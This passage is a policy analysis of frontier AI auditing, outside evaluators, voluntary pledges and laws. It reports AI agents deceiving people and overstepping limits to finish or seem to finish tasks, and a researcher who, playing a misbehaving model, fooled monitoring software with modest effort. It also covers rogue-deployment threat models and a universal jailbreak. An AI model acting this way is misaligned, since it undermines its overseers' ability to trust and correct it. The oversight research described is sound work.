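| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months; tests through an API and a few internal documents | Standard tests found no glaring danger in this system | Abilities that take sophisticated effort to bring out; practice that departs from the documents; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000; possible now |
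| 2: moderate | Several months or more; some access to model internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | The company's own tests hold up when repeated, and it followed its procedures in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
| 3: high | Several years; full access to models, constant monitoring, authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year; perhaps early 2027 |
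| 4: very high | Continuous; hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year; perhaps late 2027 |

The levels differ most in how far the auditor must trust the company. At level 1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. At level 2, they gather their own evidence but assume that the parts they sample are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them. Level 3 audits are meant to detect most deception. Level 4 is for cases where neither side trusts the other at all, such as an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety.

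Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for all frontier AI because evaluators can already do it and it provides more evidence than a company's own assessment. They set level 2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, because more depends on these companies' claims and a level 1 auditor cannot tell whether staff follow the written rules. This group might include, for example, any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the best. Brundage and colleagues do not yet ask for levels 3 and 4 because much of the necessary technology, such as reliable ways to account for all of a company's computing, was not ready.

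Cost is a weak reason to refuse level 2. At the Illinois law's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million audit would cost a company 0.2% of that revenue. Confidentiality and the demands on senior staff are more serious obstacles.

The levels also show which red-line commitments outsiders could verify. If a company promised to stop training a model that can copy itself, a level 2 auditor could confirm that the company stopped the run it had disclosed, but could not rule out a secret one. Ruling one out would take level 3, which the paper described as very difficult in early 2026. Until level 3 becomes practical, a promise to halt development rests partly on trust, even if the developer cooperates fully with its auditors.

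### The developers' version

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published five months earlier by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes outside assessment more cautiously. It divides the work into confirmation, robustness and supplementation. Confirmation means checking the developer's own work by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods or following its argument from evidence to conclusion. OpenAI used this approach before it released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. It had tried to retrain the model to be as dangerous as possible, and it asked outsiders to criticise the attempt because few of them had the computing infrastructure to repeat it. OpenAI changed some of its methods in response and published its reasons for rejecting other suggestions.

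In a robustness assessment, outsiders apply their own methods, such as METR's time-horizon tests or a determined search for jailbreaks. In supplementation, they give the developer expertise it lacks, as when a biologist helps design a test for dangerous laboratory advice. This can make the developer's tests much better, but it is not a check on the developer.

The Frontier Model Forum considers outside assessment most valuable when a model is near or past a capability threshold, when its safeguards are new, or when the subject is highly specialised or classified. For a model far from any threshold, a limited check of the developer's own work may be enough. This is a sensible way to ration scarce experts, but a developer usually learns how close a model is to a threshold from its own tests. If those tests underestimate the model, the developer will bring in outsiders too late or ask too little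 of them. The baseline that Brundage and colleagues propose avoids this problem because every frontier system would get at least a level 1 audit, whatever the developer's tests showed.

The two proposals also differ on access. The Frontier Model Forum would give assessors "only the minimum information necessary", while Brundage and colleagues want access deep enough to satisfy people who distrust the company. Minimizing disclosure is ordinary security practice, and an auditor might agree with it. The dispute is over who decides what is necessary, and under the Forum's approach the developer largely does, including when to bring assessors in and how deeply they look.

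The Forum's report explicitly leaves auditing and legal compliance aside and describes what member companies do or are considering, so it would be unfair to read it as a rejection of audits. It also acknowledges the main weakness of reviewing documents, which is that they record how the developer designed a safeguard but give little evidence of how it performs under stress. Brundage and colleagues designed level 2 partly to address this weakness.

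### The minimum conditions for embedded evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter, published on 18 September 2026, resembles a set of contract terms. More than 200 people had signed it by late 2026, according to *Governance* by Transluce, a research non-profit that founded and chairs the Forum. Evaluators who work inside a company get much better access but also depend more on it.

The first condition is independence. An evaluator should keep full editorial control and disclose its conflicts of interest. The developer should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on the findings. Without these limits, a company could influence a report without editing the text, for instance by offering the evaluator a lucrative consulting contract.

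Under the second condition, developers would admit several evaluators with different expertise and let them disagree publicly. Few groups understand both biological weapons and deceptive AI, and a company that admits only one evaluator can pick the one whose methods suit it best.

The third condition is transparency about methods, findings, access and the terms of the arrangement. Developers could redact only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Evaluators could also speak to the company's board without going through management, since the managers who would otherwise pass on a warning may also want to release the model.

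The fourth requirement is protection against retaliation. An evaluator that fears a lawsuit or the loss of its funding may soften a finding even if no one asks it to. The signatories want evaluators to have reasonable protection from retaliatory litigation and to keep their funding when their findings are unflattering.

The fifth condition is the most demanding. Evaluators would get the same access as the senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, including the same tools and offices and private conversations with staff, with exceptions for data that belongs to customers and other third parties. Tying access to a real job makes the commitment easier to check than a promise of "appropriate" access, which is open to dispute. For example, if a company's own risk assessor can read the training logs and the evaluator cannot, the company has broken its commitment.

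The signatories want developers and governments to standardise and enforce conditions like these. They point to AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 bars payment that depends on results, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest such as financial dependence, and lets them decide what to measure and what counts as failure. Early users include METR and SecureBio, a biosecurity group.

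A checklist like this saves a small non-profit from negotiating every term with a much larger company, but it can have gaps. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, complains that AEF-1's check on employment overlooks recent jobs and pending offers, and that the standard does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling the evaluator. Better drafting could fix both problems. He also objects that an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to please the company, which is much harder to fix in a contract.

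### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR had tried a version of this approach before the letter appeared. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. The companies also answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally and how quickly it was improving. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission.

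METR sent each company a private report, and the companies decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval. They received a draft one week before planned publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. Some of METR's earlier agreements had required it to submit reports for approval, so this arrangement gave it more editorial control.

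In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR grouped its evidence under means, motive and opportunity. To assess means, it used six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. When progress was easy to verify, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no case in which agents had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

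The evidence on opportunity came partly from a METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes, which correspond to a model's chain of thought. METR concluded that models at the time would have found it very hard to evade the monitoring in this way, because they needed to reason in writing to solve hard problems. An evaluator could not have reached this conclusion by testing a public product.

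METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have kept it running if the company had made a serious effort to shut it down. It expected this limit to weaken substantially within months.

METR also studied how much AI speeds up people's work through a survey, a much less direct method. The 349 technical workers surveyed reported that AI tools had changed the value of their work by a median factor of 1.4 to 2, according to METR's *Featured Research*. METR warned of reasons to doubt the size of the effect. People are poor judges of how much a tool helps them, so an evaluator who wants to know how much AI is speeding up a company's research would learn more from the company's records than from asking its staff.

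The companies kept a good deal of influence over the Frontier Risk Report. Until it approved the disclosure of its information, any company could have withdrawn without public notice, even because it disliked its private report. Companies could also redact or anonymise their non-public information, which removed some interesting supporting details. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also admitted that it had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that it had tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It said it did this because its work depends on good relations with them.

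This candour makes the report more credible, and METR stands by its conclusions. But readers learned about risk across four companies and very little about which company managed it best, which a customer or regulator might most want to know. The terms in the September letter would have let METR keep more of what it cut. METR has since listed a second exercise, covering August to October 2026.

### Finding a danger without the power to stop a release

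Even perfect access does not give an evaluator any say over what the company does next. In April 2026, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.5, which the UK's AI Security Institute rated as the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks. OpenAI planned to release a version to the general public and rely on safeguards to block dangerous requests. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets around the safeguards on a wide range of requests.

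OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem, and that other outside testers it had engaged had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak they had verified. The institute was unable to test that version properly, and OpenAI released the model anyway. The safeguards may well have worked. OpenAI also monitored requests and banned suspicious accounts, so a jailbreak would not necessarily have led to an attack. But the institute's finding concerned a version that was never released to the public, and people outside OpenAI had to rely on the company's account of the final one.

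Evaluations normally feed a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before a developer decides on release, as Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute explained in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). With GPT-5.5, the institute did not get to complete the retesting. Nothing obliged OpenAI to wait, or to follow the institute's advice if it had found another jailbreak, and better access would not have changed that. Apollo Research similarly warned in September that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

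There are good arguments against letting evaluators block a release. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the test's specific settings. An evaluator with a veto could therefore keep a useful model off the market because of a problem that would never arise in practice. The developer would also put much more pressure on an evaluator with that power, and a small non-profit has no public mandate to make such decisions for everyone else.

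A developer can give evaluators some influence over releases without giving them a general veto. Direct access to the board, as demanded in the September letter, would at least let evaluators warn people who can stop a release. The developer could also promise not to release a model until a named evaluator has tested the final version of its safeguards, and set a deadline for the evaluator so that it cannot delay the release indefinitely. If the developer went ahead without the test, it would have to say so publicly on the day of release. For red lines, the developer should also promise to stop the release if an evaluator finds that the model has crossed one, unless a second evaluator disagrees. In April, only OpenAI could decide whether to delay GPT-5.5, though a few more days might have been enough to settle the question about the model.

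## The case for voluntary schemes, and the reasons developers give for declining stricter ones

OpenAI's executives made the final decision on GPT-5.5, and many people in the industry and the Trump administration think developers should keep that authority. Their first argument for voluntary schemes is that developers know their own models. A developer's staff trained the model, read its logs and saw where it failed, so they can design safeguards for its actual weaknesses. A legislator has to write one rule for every model, including models that nobody has built yet.

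Voluntary standards can also keep up with the technology. Anthropic lists four versions of its safety framework published between 24 February and 26 May 2026, and it released marked-up copies of the last three to show the changes. Few legislatures could pass a bill in that time, though a company can loosen its standards just as quickly.

Voluntary pledges also arrive sooner than laws. Seven companies made their first joint promises to the White House in July 2023. Three years later, Illinois passed the first state law requiring independent audits, which start only in 2028. On 3 December 2026, about two months after the White House Accord was signed, its signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of that month, CNA reported. If they meet that deadline, they will have auditors a year before the Illinois requirement begins.

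Defenders of voluntary schemes also fear that mistakes written into law will be hard to undo. A company can quickly drop a useless safeguard, but a legislature needs a majority to repeal one, and firms that sell compliance services may lobby against repeal. This worry applies much more to statutes than to executive rules. According to PPC Land, President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order, which had placed duties on developers, on his first day back in office in January 2025. Legislators can also make a statute easier to correct. For example, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, but the European Commission may change that number without a new act.

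The best evidence for the voluntary approach is that companies copy one another. Anthropic (2026), announcing the latest revision of its framework, pointed out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones within months of its first version in 2023. It added that the principles behind these frameworks had informed later rules in California, New York and the EU. Legislators did benefit from having working examples, but this argument supports voluntary schemes as a step towards legislation rather than a substitute for it.

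Some observers suspect that companies want to avoid legislation altogether. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, saw developers' cooperation with government testers as part of an attempt to prevent strict American and British rules. That may be right, though outside testing can find real problems whatever a company's motive for allowing it.

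However, a voluntary scheme does not protect a company from compulsion. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it, according to Fortune (2026). Ten days after the signing, the government put Anthropic's newest models under export controls. A developer that prefers voluntary pledges to legislation may instead face an improvised government order, which is harder to plan for than either.

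### The White House Accord of September 2026

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign.

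The one-page accord, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, commits each company to four measures. The company will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially for cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats. An internal team will check that this monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator will also check it. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from both and make sure the company fixes any problems.

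These commitments have no legal force. The signatories promised to carry them out "regardless of whether this is required of companies", and acknowledged that it might later make sense to write them into law. People close to the accord disagreed about how much it had settled. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

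The accord's main weakness is that the auditor checks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories named no common auditor or testing method and left standards to later meetings. An auditor could therefore confirm that a control works as intended even if the company has set it to trigger far too late.

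One promise in the accord comes close to a red line because it limits behaviour. The companies said they would ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", an obvious response to the summer's attacks. But they specified no test, no deadline and no duty to withdraw a model that breaks this limit. Two weeks earlier, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology had told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour by themselves. She wanted a duty on companies to fix what the testers find, and channels for telling affected outsiders about failed checks. In the accord, the companies did promise to fix problems, but the auditors report to the board, and none of the four measures provides for telling anyone outside the company.

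### The Paris call of 9 November 2026

The Paris call is longer, and its signatories include governments. The published lists of signatories differ because the organisers kept updating them. On the day of the call, Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six governments, ten companies and four civil-society groups. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). Sakana AI, a Japanese company, appears only on the Canadian list.

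Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the accord and the Paris call.

The signatories made three main commitments. They will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. They accept that everyone in the industry is responsible for safety according to their role, and will follow standards that national authorities set or recognise. They will also share information about serious incidents, and the governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

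Developers, for their part, promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to keep the means to shut a model down, "including during training and internal use". Including internal use improves on promises that cover only released products, because the summer's attacks happened during internal testing. But the promise covers only operations within the developer's control. Several signatories publish model weights for anyone to download, and they cannot shut down copies on other people's computers.

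The promise of outside evaluation is much weaker. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could keep this promise without changing what it does. The signatories also set no shared limits on risk, no timetable and no penalties. On incident reporting, they agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The French safety group CeSIA criticised the call as too weak, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* said it was unclear how anyone would enforce it.

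Even so, the promise to follow standards set by national authorities could matter a good deal, because the companies have already said they will comply if a signatory government adopts a strict standard. The call is weak today mainly because the standards do not yet exist.

### Stopping alone: Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026

Companies that accept voluntary schemes still decline particular terms, most often on the grounds that one company stopping alone would help no one. Anthropic gave this reason when it withdrew its best-known red-line commitment on 24 February 2026.

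Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, matched each level of dangerous capability with required safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic as saying it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" whenever its safety procedures could not keep up.

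Version 3.0 replaced this rule with two lists, one of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

What Anthropic recommends for all developers can differ a lot from what it promises to do itself. If a model could help an expert team make a biological weapon far deadlier than Covid-19, Anthropic thinks any developer of that model should make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to steal or reliably jailbreak it. Anthropic itself promises to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use, although it designed them mainly against attackers with modest resources.

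Anthropic describes the reason as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME, in a remark reprinted by Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The announcement also said that the thresholds had proved ambiguous, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that some of the planned safeguards might be impossible for one company. For example, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible".

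The argument about rivals has some force, although how much a company loses by stopping alone depends on how the others respond. But Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". It could have kept the pledge and added an exception, much like the one in OpenAI's framework, for when a rival went ahead without comparable safeguards. Instead, it promised to try to meet the industry-wide recommendations only when it could be confident that other developers were doing the same, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. An exception would have required Anthropic to show that a rival was being reckless before it could continue, whereas the new policy lets it continue unless it is confident that its rivals are being careful.

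Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on his blog thezvi, that some of them now consider every developer's safety commitments worthless. That goes too far, because Anthropic announced the policy change openly and took on new duties, including a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, in some circumstances, review by outside experts. The reports will also identify gaps between its own safeguards and those it recommends to the industry, so readers may learn more from them than they would have from the old policy.

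Anthropic hopes that publicising these gaps will encourage better public policy. It once hoped that reaching a threshold would do the same, by giving it evidence to show governments and other companies. A leading company that stopped training a model and explained why would probably have alarmed governments more than a list of gaps in a long report.

### Legal uncertainty and overreach: Meta and the EU code

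On 18 July 2025, Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote on LinkedIn that the company would not sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. He said the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also predicted that it would hold back frontier models in Europe and the European companies that build on them.

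His complaint about scope has some basis. For instance, the Act requires developers of the riskiest models to evaluate them, but the Code also asks signatories, with some exceptions, to bring in independent outside evaluators. Meta had more reason than most developers to worry about duties that continue after release, because at the time it published the weights of its main models.

Legal uncertainty is a much weaker reason for refusing this Code. Meta had to obey the Act either way, and declining the Code probably left it with more uncertainty, because it then had to work out for itself what the Act's general terms require. It could also have signed only part of the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter because it thought the copyright provisions went too far. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole Code.

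### Trade secrets and security

Google signed with misgivings. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote on 30 July 2025 that requirements that "expose trade secrets" could discourage model development in Europe. The fear is reasonable, because a page describing a successful training method could save a rival months of work.

Security is a related concern because every outsider with access to a model's weights is another person whom a foreign intelligence service could bribe or hack. Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends that developers of the strongest models have controls that could stop even their own chief executive from misusing those models. An evaluator with an employee's access would need to work under the same controls.

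But these are reasons to limit publication, and a company can let someone inspect a document without publishing it. Anthropic redacts the public version of its risk reports but promises its outside reviewers an unredacted or minimally redacted copy. Companies already show secrets to their accountants and lawyers on similar terms. In September 2026, Musk went much further, proposing that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese companies test one another's models before release. Few companies would choose to be tested by a rival, but he evidently thought the tests could be done without revealing too much confidential information. Most disputes over secrecy are about who decides what to withhold, which the developer and the evaluator can negotiate.

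### Immature tests

Developers also object that nobody can yet reliably measure whether a model has reached a limit. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

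An imperfect test can still be useful if people act on it sensibly. Suppose that ten out of every 100 new models are dangerous, and that a test flags 80% of the dangerous ones but also 20% of the safe ones. It would flag eight dangerous models and 18 safe ones. A law that banned every flagged model would ban more than two safe models for each dangerous one. But if a flag only led to a closer examination, the examiners could concentrate on 26 models instead of 100. Two of the 74 cleared models would be dangerous, which is under 3%, compared with 10% of all new models.

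The immaturity of tests is therefore a good reason not to write a particular test into law with an automatic penalty, but it gives little support for letting a developer release a model whenever the results are unclear. When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had passed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards. Similarly, its recommendations for the industry ask developers to make a strong argument that a model is safe, but leave the choice of test open. Anthropic admits that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument, so it thinks third parties should probably judge the arguments.

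### Cost and delay

Executives complain more about delay than about auditors' fees. Walker also warned in the statement against "steps that slow approvals". Suppose a company earns $40 billion a year and expects its next model to raise that by a tenth. A four-week wait would cost it about $300 million in revenue, 300 times the cost of a $1 million audit. Customers would also lose from the wait, especially if the model would have helped them repair software or find a medicine.

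Such a wait could still be worthwhile. A delay that costs $300 million is justified if it lowers the probability of a $300 billion harm, which is within OpenAI's definition of severe, by 0.1 percentage points. But the company pays for the delay, while the public would suffer most of the harm. A developer can therefore sincerely consider a safety measure too expensive even when its benefit to the public would exceed its cost.

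Anthropic reported that it put its protections against chemical and biological weapons in place on its own and "at reasonable costs", though it warned that stricter ones might cost much more. Developers can reduce delays from outside testing by letting it start during training.

### National rules and the dispute over SB 1047

In 2024, several companies opposed a California bill, SB 1047, partly because they wanted any such rules to come from the federal government. The bill would have applied to developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. Those developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

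On 21 August 2024, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to state senator Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 1047. Kwon preferred federal policy to "a patchwork of state laws" and warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Google and Meta also sent letters objecting to the bill, and Meta was particularly worried that it would discourage the release of open models. In July, Anthropic had asked for amendments, mainly so that the state would punish companies for harm instead of policing their precautions in advance. After legislators made many of the changes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Governor Gavin Newsom in August that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Elon Musk also supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

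National rules have advantages over state rules. A company cannot sensibly train a different model for each state, so the strictest state could end up setting policy for the whole country. Wiener replied that he too would have liked Congress to act but doubted that it would, and that OpenAI had not criticised any specific provision of the bill. His doubt proved justified, as Anthropic was still circulating a draft of a federal law in October 2026.

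The companies have since taken different positions. Anthropic still preferred federal rules but endorsed California's next bill, SB 53, in September 2025, arguing that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. By September 2026 it was backing the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators. Meta called SB 53 a positive step, but in September 2025 it started a political fund to support state candidates who favour lighter regulation of AI.

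The obvious test of a company's preference for national rules is whether it supports an equally strict national law. OpenAI now supports such a law on outside evaluation. But companies risk little by supporting a bill that is far from passing, so their lobbying on the details will be better evidence.

### Three kinds of refusal

A company can refuse a limit, refuse to let outsiders check whether it keeps to the limit, or refuse to make the arrangement legally binding. It may do one of these without the others, so describing it simply as for or against regulation, as people often do, is too crude. For example, Anthropic withdrew a limit in the same document in which it called for third parties to govern all frontier developers. Meta promised to hire an outside auditor a year after it refused the EU code.

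ETV Bharat reported on 15 September 2026 that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had also implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns, which suggests he accepts restraint but wants each company to decide for itself.

The table shows which kinds of terms six large developers had accepted or declined by the end of November 2026. All six had signed the Seoul commitments of May 2024, so each had accepted some limit in principle. A missing signature is weaker evidence than a stated refusal, because a company may stay out of an agreement without explaining why.

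| Developer | The limit itself | Outside checking | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Withdrew its pledge to pause whatever rivals do (February 2026) | Promised embedded evaluators (September 2026) | Sought weaker enforcement in SB 1047 (July 2024); endorsed SB 53 (September 2025) |
| Google | No stated refusal | Agreed to an outside auditor (September 2026); did not sign the Paris call (November 2026) | Objected to SB 1047 (2024); signed the EU code with misgivings (2025) |
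| Meta | Implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary (September 2026) | Agreed to an outside auditor (September 2026); did not sign the Paris call (November 2026) | Objected to SB 1047 (2024); refused the EU code (July 2025) |
| Microsoft | No stated refusal | Did not sign the accord (September 2026); signed the Paris call (November 2026) | Signed the EU code (2025) |
| OpenAI | Reserved the right to lower safeguards if a rival does (April 2025) | Admitted embedded evaluators but may withhold information (November 2026) | Opposed SB 1047 (August 2024); backed the FRONTIER Act (September 2026) |
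| xAI | Had no condition for halting development in its framework (December 2025) | Agreed to an outside auditor (September 2026) | Backed SB 1047 through Musk (August 2024); signed one of the EU code's three chapters (July 2025) |

By late 2026, none of the six companies rejected outside checking altogether, and they argued mostly about its terms. OpenAI had also become less opposed to legally binding requirements. The companies have been much less willing to accept a limit that would make them stop while a rival continued. A developer that accepts auditors but no firm limit lets outsiders see how dangerous its model is but still decides for itself whether to release it.

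### If every rival had to follow the same rule

Some of these reasons depend on competition. If every developer, including those in China, had to stop at the same point, and inspectors could check whether they had, no developer would be stopping alone. Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 would then no longer apply. The company accepts this, since it wants third parties to hold all frontier developers to its industry-wide recommendations. The preference for national over state rules would also disappear if the common rule were national or international.

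Concerns about cost and secrecy would be weaker under a common regime, but they would remain. A company that waits four weeks to release a model would no longer lose customers to a rival that did not wait, although customers would still get useful models later. Anthropic's policy states that developers under a credible common regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their model weights. They would still have to guard against criminals and governments outside the regime, and their training methods would remain commercially valuable.

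Legal uncertainty could matter more under a mandatory scheme. Meta could decline the EU code and comply with the Act in some other way, but developers would have no alternative to a badly worded rule that applied to all of them. Some technical obstacles would also remain. If no company can currently protect its models from the most capable states, requiring that protection by law would not make it possible, although governments could help provide it or forbid the training of models that need it.

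Immature tests would be just as much of a problem under a mandatory scheme. Requiring every company to use a poor test would not improve the test, and it could do harm by giving all developers the same blind spot.

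## The case for mandatory schemes, and what existing laws require

If developers will accept a firm limit only when their rivals face the same one, in practice governments have to impose it on all of them. The argument for legal duties rests on four premises: harm from frontier AI falls largely on people outside the company, a company can withdraw a pledge once it becomes expensive to keep, outsiders cannot check practices they have no access to, and only a law binds a developer that refuses to join a voluntary scheme. All four are at least partly true, but the objections to them affect what a good law would contain.

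### Harm to people outside the company

Hugging Face suffered the attack even though it gained nothing from OpenAI's security tests. When outsiders bear much of the loss, a company will usually take more risk than the public would choose.

The best objection to mandatory schemes is that courts already make companies pay for the damage they cause. A developer that expects to pay has a reason to be careful, and legislators don't have to guess which precautions will work. Anthropic made a similar argument in 2024, when it asked California to punish developers for causing harm instead of enforcing precautions.

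But a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion sees a 1% chance that its next model will cause $300 billion in damage. The expected harm is $3 billion, but the owners can lose no more than $100 billion, so their expected loss is only $1 billion. They would have no financial reason to spend $2 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though it would spare society $3 billion in expected harm. The example also assumes that victims can prove which model harmed them, which may be difficult. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, adds that liability cannot undo a catastrophe.

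This premise therefore supports legal precautions most strongly when the harm would be too large to compensate. American lawmakers have set a much lower threshold of about 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. The largest developers could pay $1 billion, so the courts might be enough for property damage of that size, but money is a much poorer remedy for deaths.

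### Pledges under pressure

A company can drop a voluntary pledge just when it starts to matter, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its promise to pause. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that Americans would never let companies in other dangerous industries abandon safety reviews this way.

Defenders of voluntary schemes can reply that legislators retreat too. New York's RAISE Act originally required annual independent audits, but lawmakers dropped the requirement before the bill became law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 still barred developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the Act close to California's law. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before any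 court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Developers also influence the laws that regulate them. Rebecca Kern, a technology policy reporter, said in Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had helped shape the New York and Illinois bills before they passed.

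A law can be changed, but more slowly than a company policy, and legislators have to change it in public. Colorado's retreat from its AI law took two years and a vote. The advantage of law is smaller than its advocates sometimes suggest, but it is greatest when a developer has a finished model and is most tempted to relax its commitments.

### Evidence that only the company holds

Under a voluntary scheme, developers decide how much outsiders see. A law can give auditors the right to access records, staff and systems, and can penalize companies that refuse.

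However, a right of access is of little use without people who can interpret what they find. Khan writes that there is no meaningful pool of third parties qualified to audit frontier AI, and no agreement on how to measure loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself. Compulsion might also make companies less forthcoming. The four developers that worked with METR on its *Frontier Risk Report* gave it access voluntarily, while a company under legal orders may hand over the minimum and have a lawyer sit in on every interview.

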